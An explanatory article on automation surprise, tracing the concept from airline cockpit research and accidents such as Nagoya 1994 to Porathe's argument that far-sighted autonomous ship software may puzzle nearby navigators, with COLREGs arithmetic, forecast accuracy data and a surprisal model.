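# Automation surprise: when a machine that looks further ahead acts in ways people do not expect

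## What automation surprise is and why foresight might cause it

An automation surprise is a mismatch between what people expect an automated system to do and what it does. People notice the mismatch only once the system behaves oddly. The term comes from research on airline cockpits in the 1980s and 1990s, and is now also used in discussions of autonomous ships, which software steers for all or part of a voyage.

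Thomas Porathe sketched a possible maritime case in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (2019). The software controlling a cargo ship tracks all the traffic over a very long range. It calculates that the ship will come too close to another vessel several hours from now, and it turns the ship at once. An officer on the bridge of a nearby ship sees the turn but can find no reason for it on the radar or out of the window. This differs from a malfunction because the software may be entirely right about a coming conflict that the officer cannot see.

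### Porathe's argument

Porathe, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, wrote while Norway was preparing for the *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre container ship. It was to sail without a crew along a busy stretch of the southern coast, among gas carriers and, in summer, kayaks. Porathe argues that as long as people steer some of the vessels at sea, all vessels must follow a limited number of simple rules that everyone there knows, and software must act in ways that human navigators can predict.

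He then says that a navigating computer could outperform an officer by keeping watch without tiring, sensing more of its surroundings, holding more options open while deciding, and looking further into the future. Looking further ahead causes the trouble, because a ship that acts on a forecast several hours long may manoeuvre for reasons that a person with a shorter view cannot work out. People on nearby ships need to read its intentions correctly because they choose which collision rule to apply based on that reading. Porathe concludes that the software should focus on humanlike behaviour, choosing actions that a competent person would plausibly choose in the same situation.

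In that conclusion, Porathe recommends humanlike behaviour, calls it "automation transparency", and proposes that the ship display its intentions. The foresight argument alone does not show whether behaving like a human or displaying intentions is better. A ship that behaves like a human navigator gives up the early turn, while one that displays its intentions can still make it, provided that the officer nearby sees the display and believes it.

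Porathe calls his text a discussion paper, and it should be weighed as one, because it describes no trial in which an early manoeuvre puzzled a crew and no voyage on which a ship made such a manoeuvre. *Your friendly and communicative MASS* (2021), whose title uses the regulators' abbreviation for "maritime autonomous surface ship", is a concept paper that repeats the argument. Porathe's account of sea traffic gives some reason to doubt forecasts of "several hours". A forecast extrapolates present courses and speeds, and he points out that the intentions of other ships may be unknown. In crowded water, such as the traffic he shows around Skagen at the northern tip of Denmark, giving way to one ship can lead to a conflict with the next, and nobody can predict the cascade that follows. Forecasts of that length are easier to believe on the open ocean, or among ships that share their voyage plans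 electronically, which several research projects have worked on.

### The origin of the concept in airline cockpits

The concept is about thirty years older than the ship example. Earl Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years of work with crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then an advanced airliner with a highly automated cockpit. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

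Wiener often summarized pilots' confusion about automation in three questions: What is it doing now? Why is it doing that? What will it do next? Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, added a fourth, about how the crew had got into the current mode. They were studying the flight management system, a computer that can fly the aircraft from take-off through landing once pilots have loaded a route. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) gives the usual definition of an automation surprise, a situation in which the automatic flight system surprises its crew by something it does or fails to do. For example, an aircraft can surprise its pilots by flying on level when they expect it to descend.

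*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how an automation surprise unfolds. It begins with a misunderstanding. For example, a pilot may enter an instruction that would be right in a different setting, or the system may change its own setting in response to its sensors. The crew then expect the system to do something other than what it is going to do. Usually nothing happens for a while. Although the displays carry the relevant data, crews generally discover the mismatch only when the aircraft does something odd, such as passing the point where it should have begun its descent or climbing through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time left to recover.

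A mode is a setting that determines how the machine responds to a given input or situation. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots used one display to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same on the display, and the active mode determined which one the aircraft would follow. A mental model is a person's working idea of how the machine behaves. In a simulator study by the same researchers, some pilots entered a new target for the flight path and were puzzled when the aircraft did not follow it. They had not switched on a mode that would pursue the target. In their mental model, the computer would treat the new number as a request, as a human colleague would have.

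From surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, Woods and Sarter concluded that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions converge:

1. The machine acts on its own, without an immediately preceding command from its human partner.
2. The user's mental model has gaps about how the machine works in different situations.
3. Feedback is weak about what the machine is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the world.

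### Predictability, legibility and transparency

Cockpit researchers mainly studied whether pilots could follow what their own machine was doing. Roboticists later studied the related problem of how a person watching a machine tries to make sense of its movements. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legibility from predictability, two properties that people tend to treat as one.

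Predictability is how well a person who knows the machine's goal can say beforehand what it will do. Legibility is how quickly a person can infer the machine's goal from watching it. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with making coffee. Someone who knows that a friend wants coffee expects the friend to pour beans into the grinder, which is an inference from goal to action. Someone who sees the beans go into the grinder infers that the friend wants coffee, which is an inference from action to goal.

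The properties can conflict when a robot reaches for one of two objects. Suppose a green object and a red one stand close together, and the robot's target is the green one. Reaching straight for it is predictable, because an observer who knows the goal would expect that motion. But an observer who does not know the goal cannot tell at first which object the robot is reaching for. The robot can make the goal clear early by swinging its hand wide, away from the red object. That motion is legible but less predictable, because an observer who knows the goal would not expect a detour.

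Transparency, the third of these properties, means showing people what the machine perceives, intends and will do next. For example, a screen on a ship's bridge could show the planned track of a nearby autonomous ship. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) tried to put the vocabulary in order in *Explicability?* and found that some planning researchers use "transparent" for what Dragan and Srinivasa call legible.

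The unexplained turn at sea can fail on all three counts. An officer who knows where the ship is bound does not expect the turn. One who does not know may infer the wrong destination from it. Without a display of the ship's plan, neither can correct the mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues give a similar small example, in which a robot on a grid avoids the direct path to its goal because its protruding arm might hit a wall. The observer sees a needless detour because their idea of the robot leaves out the arm, much as the officer on the ship is missing the forecast behind the turn.

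### Which conditions a longer look-ahead worsens

Look-ahead is how far into the future an agent works out the consequences of its actions. A longer look-ahead has little effect on the first of Woods and Sarter's conditions, that the machine can act without orders. Software that looks ten minutes ahead already turns the ship without an order, so looking three hours ahead doesn't make it more independent. The only difference may be that it acts at moments when nobody else sees a need to.

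The second condition gets worse, in a way that did not arise in the cockpit studies. The gaps found there were mostly in pilots' knowledge of what a certain mode did or when the system would leave it. Training can in principle fill such gaps, even if airlines have too little time for it. But an officer watching an autonomous ship might know its destination, its sensors and every rule in its software, and still expect the wrong action, because predicting the right one requires working out how all the surrounding traffic will move for hours ahead.

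Planning theory can describe this kind of gap. According to the textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a robot's actions may become uninterpretable when they depart from what the human's model of the robot predicts. Chakraborti and colleagues note that such predictions depend on the observer's computing ability, as well as on beliefs about the machine's goals and capabilities. They found surprisingly little work on the role of computing ability. Almost all the planners they reviewed assumed an observer who reasons perfectly, and they suggested modelling "depth-bounded humans" instead, which would limit the plans that the observer can consider. This comes close to a formal version of Porathe's point, but they suggested it only in passing and did not test it.

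The third condition also gets worse, unless the display changes along with the software. A screen that shows only the present situation cannot explain a turn whose cause lies three hours away. Woods and Sarter had complained that cockpit displays captured only the current configuration, and they asked for displays that show what should happen next and when. Displaying future behaviour is difficult too because, as Sarter and Woods noted in 1993, the machine's later actions depend on events that have not happened yet. The further ahead the software plans, the more often it will have to revise what it has shown.

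The idea that foresight might cause automation surprise is an inference from the cockpit findings. Woods and Sarter studied machines whose modes and poor displays confused pilots, but they did not compare machines that look further ahead with those that look less far ahead.

Automation can also surprise people because its model of the world is wrong. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) deals with literal-minded automation, meaning a system that cannot tell whether its model matches the world it is in. Such a system can act correctly by its own model and still do harm. In Porathe's case, by contrast, the machine's model is accurate and reaches further than the officer's. The two cases look identical from the bridge of another ship, because in both a vessel turns for no visible reason. An officer who has learned to assume that the computer must have detected something will be right in Porathe's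 case but in danger when the machine's model is wrong.

### Operators and bystanders

The cockpit research is about operators, who direct or supervise the machine, whereas Porathe's officer is a bystander, who must act around the machine without controlling it. *Interaction Between Manned and Autonomous Ships* (2019) argues that the real challenge for unmanned ships will be interacting with bystanders on the bridges of other vessels, despite the hope that removing the crew will remove human error.

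An operator has had training on the particular system, sits in front of its displays and can override it. Woods and Sarter's proposed remedies all rely on this relationship. They want manufacturers to cut the number of modes, improve the feedback, give users better ways to redirect the machine without switching it off, and train crews to operate the system as well as understand how it works.

Bystanders get hardly any of that. A fishing skipper cannot take a course on the software of every ship that might pass, and cannot switch it off. The skipper can see the hull, and may also have a radar echo or the position that larger ships must broadcast by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The first condition for surprise always holds for bystanders, because the machine never acts on their command. The skipper's mental model comes from years of watching ships with people at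 the helm. Unless someone builds a channel for more feedback, the skipper gets it mostly from the ship's movements.

One manoeuvre can therefore surprise one group and not the other. Suppose the staff of a control centre ashore watch the autonomous ship's plan on a screen. They see the distant conflict and the turn that avoids it, so the turn does not surprise them. The officer two miles from the ship sees only the turn, which may surprise him. A better screen in the control centre would not help him. The remedies for bystanders are behaviour that makes sense without explanation, rules that both sides know, and signals that anyone nearby can receive.

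### The collision rules an officer relies on

Navigators base much of what they expect from other ships on the international collision regulations of 1972, known as the COLREGs. Readers need to know only a few of these rules to follow the argument.

When two power-driven ships are crossing and risk colliding, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way vessel and must keep out of the way. It must take "early and substantial" action to keep well clear and, if circumstances allow, avoid passing ahead of the other ship. The other ship, the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed. It may act on its own once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking the required action, and it must act when the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself. When ships cannot see one another in restricted visibility,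 both must take avoiding action.

Navigators judge the danger of collision by the closest point of approach, the smallest distance that will separate two ships if both keep their course and speed. Porathe cites a guideline from the Nautical Institute, a professional body, that recommends at least two nautical miles in open sea and one in restricted waters. The rules he discusses give no such figures, nor do they define "early" in miles or minutes or "substantial" in degrees. They refer instead to "the ordinary practice of seamen", which varies from place to place. An officer of a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark told Porathe that his ship was so quick and manoeuvrable that it kept out of the way of everything that moved, whether or not the rules required it to.

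Rough arithmetic shows how these rules apply to a ship that looks far ahead. At 15 knots, a ship covers 45 nautical miles in three hours. A turn of only about two and a half degrees at the start would put it two miles to one side of its old track by then. If it waits until six miles before the same point, it needs to turn about eighteen degrees. A foresighted turn may therefore be very early but far from substantial, and an officer nearby could easily miss it. The turns that puzzle people would have to be larger, such as a detour around a whole area of traffic.

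The timing of a turn could matter more than its size. The stand-on vessel's duty to hold its course begins when there is a risk of collision, and the rules set no distance for this. Software that follows the rules would presumably hold its course once it classified a nearby ship as a risk, whatever it predicted for later in the day. Until then it is free to turn, but the officer on the nearby ship may already think the duty applies and may have begun to give way, expecting the other ship to hold its course.

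Porathe describes a collision in the English Channel that happened in this way, though no computer controlled either ship. In 1972 the ferry *St. Germain* was sailing from Dunkirk to Dover when her captain began a slow turn to port. He meant to run south-west, outside the shipping lanes, until he found a clearer place to cross them. The pilot of the bulk carrier *Adarte*, coming up the lanes, recognised the ferry on radar and assumed she would cross ahead of him on her usual route. That made *Adarte* the vessel required to give way, so he turned to starboard, but in a series of small steps where the rules call for substantial action. The ferry kept turning to port, into the path he was taking to avoid her. She sank after the collision, and some of her passengers died.

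## How a longer look-ahead changes what a machine does

Two agents with the same goal and the same facts can choose differently if one of them counts consequences further into the future. A little notation shows when this happens.

Divide a voyage into steps of, say, ten minutes. Each step earns a score, r, which falls when the ship burns extra fuel, loses time or runs into danger. The value of an action a over a horizon of H steps is the total score of the best plan that starts with a:

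V(a, H) = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H)

The machine takes the action with the highest value. An officer on a nearby ship predicts the machine's choice with a rougher version of the same sum, but stops after h steps, where h is smaller than H. (Researchers have estimated h for people from the moves they choose in games.)

Suppose a ship can either keep course, which scores 0 over any horizon, or turn. Over the officer's h steps, turning only uses fuel and time, so it scores −2. Between step h and step H, turning also avoids a conflict, which adds 5 points. Turning scores +3 over the machine's full H steps, so the machine turns when the officer expects it to keep course.

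The two sums lead to different choices only if the turn's later benefit is larger than its initial loss. If the sea ahead is empty, every plan has much the same later consequences, so looking further changes nothing. A later benefit of 1 point would not change the choice either, because the turn loses 2 points at the start.

The officer can also predict correctly without a long calculation. Experienced navigators use a rule of thumb to estimate how good the ship's position will be after h steps, and add this estimate to their short sum. For example, a navigator who knows that ferries leave a certain port every evening at six expects ships to keep clear of the port at that hour, without working out any tracks. If the rule of thumb ranks positions as the full calculation would, the officer's prediction is right however small h is. The "ordinary practice of seamen" consists partly of such rules.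 They are most likely to fail in unfamiliar waters or with an unusual combination of ships.

*Bounded rationality in a dynamic alternate game* (2013) describes an economic model by Philippe Jehiel in which two players take turns and each can forecast a fixed number of moves, which may differ between them. Each player picks the action with the best average payoff over its forecast, without knowing what comes afterwards. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, so it never starts a plan that pays off only after more than N steps. Similarly, software that looked only twenty minutes ahead would never make the turn in Porathe's example.

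A longer horizon does not guarantee a better choice. *Preference at First Sight* (2016), a formal model of short-sighted decisions, allows for cases in which an agent that sees much further ends up with a smaller payoff. At sea, a ship that looks one hour ahead might turn to avoid a conflict, then meet a worse one in the second hour that it would have avoided by holding its course.

A machine can also surprise people when they look further ahead than it does. *Intelligent escalation and the principle of relativity* (2015) discusses traders such as Jérôme Kerviel, who lost the bank Société Générale almost seven billion dollars. Such a trader can reason intelligently within a short-term view and still look stupid to an observer with a longer one. A simple autopilot could puzzle an experienced captain in the same way.

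### The arithmetic of an early turn

If a ship has to pass one nautical mile to the side of a point on its present track, the tangent of the angle it must turn through is one nautical mile divided by its distance from the point.

| Time before the point | Distance to run | Turn needed | Extra distance to that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 45 miles | 1.3° | 20 m |
| 1 hour | 15 miles | 3.8° | 60 m |
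| 20 minutes | 5 miles | 11° | 180 m |
| 8 minutes | 2 miles | 27° | 440 m |

The early turn adds little distance, and delaying it from three hours ahead to twenty minutes ahead adds only about 160 metres more, or some twenty seconds of sailing. A planner needs a better reason than distance to turn hours ahead, such as other traffic that will later take up the sea room.

An officer nearby could miss the earliest of these turns because radar measures another ship's course imprecisely. Under IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004), a resolution of the UN's shipping agency, a radar should show another ship's true course to within five degrees, with 95 per cent probability, after three minutes of steady tracking. A turn of 1.3 degrees can go unnoticed within that margin, but one of 11 degrees stands out. An officer who happens to be watching the course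 that the other ship broadcasts through AIS may notice a smaller change.

The collision regulations discourage small, inconspicuous turns, even early ones. Rule 8, as printed in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), a US government edition, requires an alteration of course or speed to be "large enough to be readily apparent to another vessel observing visually or by radar", if circumstances allow. Under the same rule, navigators should avoid a succession of small alterations.

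However, Rule 8 may not apply so early, because it governs action to avoid collision. Zhao's law journal article *Shall the Vessel Being Overtaken Give Way to the Overtaking?* divides an encounter into four stages, following a standard guide by Cockcroft and Lameijer. In the "freedom stage", when the ships are far apart and there is no risk of collision yet, both may do as they like.

Rule 7 presumes a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change. But two ships heading for a collision at constant speeds keep a steady bearing the whole way, so the rule does not settle when the risk begins. A contributor to *COLREGS and Uncertainty*, a thread on a mariners' forum, observes that in one sense the *Stockholm* and the *Andrea Doria*, which collided in 1956, were at risk as soon as each left port.

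The same contributor recalls a shipping company's guide for open water that had officers assess the situation at 12 to 8 miles and manoeuvre at 8 to 4. The contributor adds that a large ship with enough sea room will turn at more than 12 miles and avoid the risk altogether. A forum post is weak evidence, but *Declarative ship arenas under favourable conditions* also reports that navigators usually manoeuvre well in advance, at mostly subjective distances. Two ships 12 miles apart, heading straight towards each other at 15 knots, would meet in 24 minutes, which suggests that many officers work with an h of roughly half an hour.

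Designers of collision-avoidance software often build Rule 8 into the planner. In *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019), the algorithm for long-term avoidance must manoeuvre in ample time and in a way other ships can easily observe. The controller in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) considers only turns above a minimum size and assumes the other ship will keep its course and speed.

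A minimum turn combined with a long horizon can produce the manoeuvre that Porathe worries about. If the minimum is 20 degrees, a ship three hours from a conflict cannot make the 1.3-degree turn. If it acts at once, it swings 20 degrees off its course, runs for about twelve minutes until it is a mile to the side, and swings back. Officers nearby would notice the turn but have no way of finding the reason for it.

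Records of human practice offer little guidance on turns made this early. Hagen, Knutsen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of COLREG-relevant parameters from historical AIS-data*, asked whether a small course change at a large distance is preferable to a large one close up. They used several years of ship tracks off Norway to measure the size of each evasive turn and the time left before the closest approach. However, their method keeps only the period when two ships are within 15 kilometres (about eight nautical miles) of each other, so it would normally miss a turn made three hours ahead.

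### How far a forecast can be trusted

The usefulness of an early turn depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. In *Protocol before progress*, Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026) tested programs that predict ships' positions from AIS tracks, using 31 days of traffic in Danish waters. When limited to a single forecast, the programs had average errors of 2.2 to 2.8 kilometres after one hour and 7.8 to 9.4 kilometres (four or five nautical miles) after three. Assuming that each ship would hold its present course and speed gave an error of 16.5 kilometres.

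If a forecast is four miles off, a ship that moves one mile aside to avoid another vessel may move towards it instead. Earlier results look better than they are. *TrAISformer* (Nguyen and Fablet, 2021) reported an average error below ten nautical miles up to about ten hours ahead. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had point out that the program's published test draws sixteen forecasts for each ship and counts only the closest. A navigator cannot know in advance which one that will be. In the Danish data, this scoring made the error look 2.1 times smaller at one hour and 2.5 times smaller at three hours.

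Danish traffic runs through narrow straits full of ferries, so the figures may be too pessimistic for the open ocean. Even so, it seems that software would usually do better to wait, because the forecast error falls by more than two thirds between three hours and one hour before the encounter, while the delay adds only about 40 metres to the route. Porathe's turn makes sense if the forecast is reliable and waiting would lengthen the route by much more than that.

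### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected an action was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave the action beforehand. If the logarithm is base 2, the unit is the bit, so an action with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits.

Calculating it requires a model of what the observer expects. A common model assumes that the observer thinks better actions are more likely, without being certain that the machine will take the best one:

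P(a) = exp(β · V(a, h)) / sum of exp(β · V(b, h)) over all available actions b

The number β measures how reliably the observer expects the machine to choose well. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. The officer in the earlier example scores keeping course at 0 and turning at −2. With β = 1, turning has a probability of 0.135 / 1.135, or 0.12, and keeping course has a probability of 0.88. The surprisal is 3.1 bits if the machine turns and 0.18 bits if it keeps course.

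An officer who could do the sum over H steps would score the turn at +3 and give it a probability of 0.95. For that officer, the turn would carry only 0.07 bits of surprise, while keeping course would carry 4.4 bits. Surprise also depends on β, the observer's confidence that the machine chooses well. If β is 2, the same turn carries 5.8 bits for the officer with the short view, because an apparently bad choice is more surprising to someone who trusts the machine.

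An action with high surprisal does not always cause an automation surprise, because the officer has to notice it. A turn of 1.3 degrees that nobody can distinguish from a steady course counts as keeping course, at 0.18 bits. Surprisal also depends on how finely the options are divided. "A turn of exactly 17 degrees" is less probable than "a turn to starboard" and so has higher surprisal, though no officer would find it any stranger. Comparisons are therefore fair only between actions on the same list. Within that limit, the measure is useful in design. Some robot planners subtract a penalty for surprisal when choosing a motion, and researchers have built related measures for road traffic.

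### Separating foresight from information, goals and error

The turn carries 3.1 bits whatever caused it. The machine's choice depends on how many steps it looks ahead, but also on the facts that go into the sum and the scores attached to them. A change or mistake in any of these can make a ship turn when an officer nearby expects it to keep its course.

Better sensors give a machine more information about its surroundings. An infrared camera may pick up an unlit boat half a mile ahead, and the ship turns at once to avoid a danger only minutes away. A machine also scores its options differently when its goal is different. The ship may be making for an anchorage, or its owner may have told it to save fuel by following a current. In the 1972 collision, the *Adarte*'s pilot had misread the *St. Germain*'s goal.

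An action based on a wrong forecast can look very much like foresight. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had trained one forecasting program on part of the US Gulf coast and tested it on the neighbouring part. Its average error one hour ahead rose from 2.2 to 24.6 kilometres, because almost all the test positions lay at longitudes missing from its training data. A ship that relied on such forecasts could turn firmly away from conflicts that were never going to happen.

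A longer look-ahead is the only cause of a surprise if the officer has the same facts and goals as the machine and a correct model of the traffic, but predicts the wrong action when looking h steps ahead and the right one when looking H steps ahead. Porathe's example does not meet this condition, because the computer also tracks ships over a very long range and so has facts the officer lacks.

The officer's equipment usually cannot detect another ship three hours before the two meet. According to the IMO, a radar should detect a ship of more than 5,000 gross tonnage at 11 miles in clear conditions and track targets out to at least 12. Mestl, Tallakstad and Castberg, in *Identifying and Analyzing Safety Critical Maneuvers from High Resolution AIS Data*, put the reliable range of AIS between ships at about 10 to 20 miles, beyond which satellites have to pick up the signals. Two ships closing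 at 30 knots cover 20 miles in forty minutes. A ship's own equipment gives hours of warning only in slow encounters, such as when one ship overtakes another that is four knots slower. Otherwise, three hours of warning requires information from a satellite or the shore.

The officer did not know about the distant ship. If only two ships are involved, a wider traffic picture would remove the surprise, because a person can extend two straight lines on a chart for three hours about as well as a computer can. When several ships react to one another, the length of the calculation becomes a separate obstacle.

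From the bridge, the officer usually cannot tell what caused the turn. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the turn is evidence for one cause over another only if it was more likely under that cause. If a distant conflict, an unlit boat, a new destination and a faulty forecast would each have produced the turn with the same probability, seeing it does not change their relative odds.

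Later events may help explain the ship's behavior if the boat comes into view or the ship settles on a course for another port. But successful foresight tends to leave little evidence, because the conflict the ship avoided never happens, and by the time it would have, the officer may be 40 miles away. An experimenter can isolate the cause more easily by holding the facts and goals fixed and changing only H.

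### How foresight can reduce surprise

The size of the turn also supports the opposite of Porathe's conclusion. A ship that plans only eight minutes ahead has to turn 27 degrees to gain a mile of clearance, when the other officer has little time to interpret the turn. A ship that plans three hours ahead needs a correction that hardly anyone would notice. If it acts before any risk of collision exists, neither ship becomes the give-way or the stand-on vessel, and neither crew has to wait for the other to do its duty. Porathe makes a similar case in *Safety of autonomous shipping* for ships that exchange their planned routes, because they can coordinate early and stay out of the close-quarters situations in which the collision rules apply.

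Even if an early turn puzzles someone, the surprise may be fairly harmless because there is time to recover, which the pilots in the cockpit studies often lacked. An officer who notices an odd turn ten miles away can keep watching the ship, or call it by radio if anyone is there to answer. Adding up the bits of surprisal over a voyage would miss this difference, because equally unexpected turns add the same amount whether they happen ten miles away or one.

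Forecast errors weaken the argument. Software that recalculates every ten minutes does so eighteen times in three hours, and if each new forecast shifts the expected meeting point by a mile or two, the ship will make a succession of small alterations of course, as the *Adarte*'s pilot did. The designer can set the software to ignore small forecast changes, but its turns will then come later and be larger.

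Looking further ahead helps most when avoiding one ship creates a conflict with another. Suppose a machine has to avoid ship A within half an hour. Turning to starboard loses 1 point and clears A, but half an hour later it puts the machine in the path of ship B, which loses 6 more. Slowing down loses 3 points and clears both ships. An officer on A who looks half an hour ahead compares −1 with −3 and expects the turn. The machine looks a full hour ahead, compares −7 with −3, and slows down. With β = 1, that surprises the officer on A by 3.1 bits, as in the earlier example. The officer on B never has to react, whereas a machine that looked only half an hour ahead would have turned for A and then needed another manoeuvre, perhaps a late one, to avoid B.

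Navigators already have to think about such chains. Under Rule 8, a change of course alone can be an effective way to avoid a close-quarters situation if, among other things, it does not lead to another one. IMO requires ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and above to have radar that can simulate a trial manoeuvre against every ship it is tracking, so an officer can test a turn before making it. The radar simulates manoeuvres only by the officer's own ship, though, so it is little help in working out why an automated ship nearby is slowing down.

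Long chains of moves are difficult for the machine too. A single ship that can turn left, turn right or keep straight every ten minutes has about 390 million possible sequences of moves in three hours, and each further ship multiplies that number. Software can discard most of them, but it has to predict how the people on the other ships will respond to know which ones matter. In tests by Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, giving one program the movements of the eight nearest vessels within 10 kilometres did not measurably improve its forecasts. Adding the distance to the nearest waterway junctions changed the error by 12 to 22 per cent. Either the program had not learned how ships react to one another, or such reactions seldom move a ship far from its route in ordinary traffic.

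Data on human practice are also scarce here, because Hagen and colleagues left out encounters in which a third vessel had affected the manoeuvre. Theory does not settle whether traffic would become calmer if every ship planned further ahead. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) found that the effect of looking ahead depends on the game, and left open which kinds of game longer foresight improves or worsens.

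## Accident reports and surveys of pilots and seafarers

Most records of automation surprise in everyday service come from aviation. They include accident investigations, incident reports filed by pilots, and surveys of several hundred airline pilots. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the people operating the machines, and the automation seldom plans far ahead. But some of the surprises involve a calculation about the future, including one that occurs when an autopilot stops a climb.

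### Levelling off

To stop climbing at 5,000 feet, an autopilot has to start levelling off before it gets there. If it slows the climb at a constant rate, the height it needs is:

height = (vertical speed)² / (2 × acceleration)

Suppose the autopilot uses a gentle 0.05 g, one twentieth of the acceleration due to gravity, or about 1.6 feet per second every second.

| Rate of climb | Height needed | Levelling off begins at | Time taken |
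|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet a minute | 190 feet | 4,810 feet | 16 seconds |
| 2,500 feet a minute | 540 feet | 4,460 feet | 26 seconds |
| 4,000 feet a minute | 1,380 feet | 3,620 feet | 41 seconds |

Pilots call this phase altitude capture. Doubling the rate of climb quadruples the height needed to level off, so a pilot used to gentle climbs may not expect capture to begin more than a thousand feet below the target altitude. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe point out in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* that the starting height differs between flights and that the crew cannot set it.

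In 1995 the NASA researcher Everett Palmer described how altitude capture surprised one crew in a study where 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. As New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree* recounts, the crew had abandoned a landing, and a controller told them to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, and during the climb the autopilot switched to altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, he turned the vertical speed wheel to set a climb of about 4,000 feet a minute, which switched the autopilot from capture to a mode that only holds a rate of climb. The aircraft flew through its target altitude, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with the altitude warning sounding. The episode took less than 20 seconds.

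The captain had armed the capture and the autopilot had started it, but his own input then cancelled it. He missed the change of mode, which the display marked by blanking one label and changing another, and thought that he had never armed the capture. The autopilot's look-ahead was not the source of his confusion, since it covered only some tens of seconds and any pilot knows that an aircraft must begin levelling off early.

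### The Nagoya accident

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), no failure or malfunction of the aircraft contributed to the crash.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which starts a go-around, where the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path. The captain noticed, told him to disengage go-around mode, and warned him twice that the aircraft was in it, but the crew did not manage to disengage it.

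Thirteen seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The investigators could not establish which one, but thought the crew may have hoped the autopilots would help them return to the approach path. In go-around mode, however, the autopilots were commanding a climb. The first officer kept pushing the control column forward to descend, against strong resistance.

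Two surfaces on an airliner's tail raise and lower its nose. The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the larger horizontal stabilizer. The autopilot can tilt the stabilizer to keep the aircraft on its intended path. As the first officer pushed the elevators towards nose-down, the autopilots tilted the stabilizer from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3, close to its limit, in about 18 seconds. The aircraft continued its approach while the two surfaces worked against each other. The crew then disconnected the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where it was.

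As the wings met the air at a steeper angle, the automatic stall protection added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over at about 510 feet, apparently still meaning to land. When he could not stop the nose from rising, he probably decided to go around. The aircraft climbed with its nose more than 50 degrees above the horizon, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had triggered the lever.

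The Commission listed twelve contributing factors, including weak feedback and gaps in the crew's mental model, which are two of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise. The pilots did not understand what happens when a pilot pushes against the autopilot, and nothing warned them directly that the stabilizer was moving so far. In Airbus's original design, a warning sounded when the stabilizer moved. The British regulator considered the sound excessive during automatic landings and asked for less of it, and Airbus then removed it altogether for flight with the autopilot in command.

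Three similar incidents had occurred, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. Airbus had since offered a modification that would let a pilot flying above 400 feet disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode by pushing on the column. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to wait to make it until the flight control computers needed repair.

The autopilot was designed to resist the column. David Learmount wrote in *Flight International* in 1996 that European certification requirements did not allow force on the column alone to disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode. The authorities wanted to keep pilots from accidentally disturbing an automatic climb after a landing attempt in very poor visibility. They dropped the requirement because of the accident.

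Learmount wrote that the crew did not seem to realize they were in go-around mode, but according to the official account, the captain named the mode aloud. A more prominent mode label would have done little to help, because he already knew which mode was active. The crew lacked a working way out of it and did not understand what the autopilot would do to the stabilizer if they opposed it. A longer look-ahead played no part, since the autopilot was simply commanding a climb.

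Learmount also described the December 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali in Colombia. A pilot entered what he thought was the identifier of a beacon on the approach, but the flight management system used different naming conventions from the charts, and in that system the identifier belonged to another beacon, 120 degrees off the aircraft's heading. The autopilot turned towards that beacon, the crew let it continue, and the aircraft flew into high ground.

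### The 2013 accident figures

The widest count of such cases is in *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration by specialists from the regulator, manufacturers, airlines and universities. The working group categorized the findings of 26 accident investigations and 20 investigations of major incidents, as well as reports that pilots had submitted to a US safety reporting system.

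In 46 per cent of the accidents, 60 per cent of the major incidents and 38 per cent of the pilots' reports, automation behaved in a way that pilots found unexpected or could not explain. Pilots selected the wrong mode, or failed to select one they needed, in 27 per cent of the accidents. There were so few accidents that each one changes the accident percentages by about four points. The group had picked events that involved control of the flight path, and it warned readers not to treat the results as rates for all accidents.

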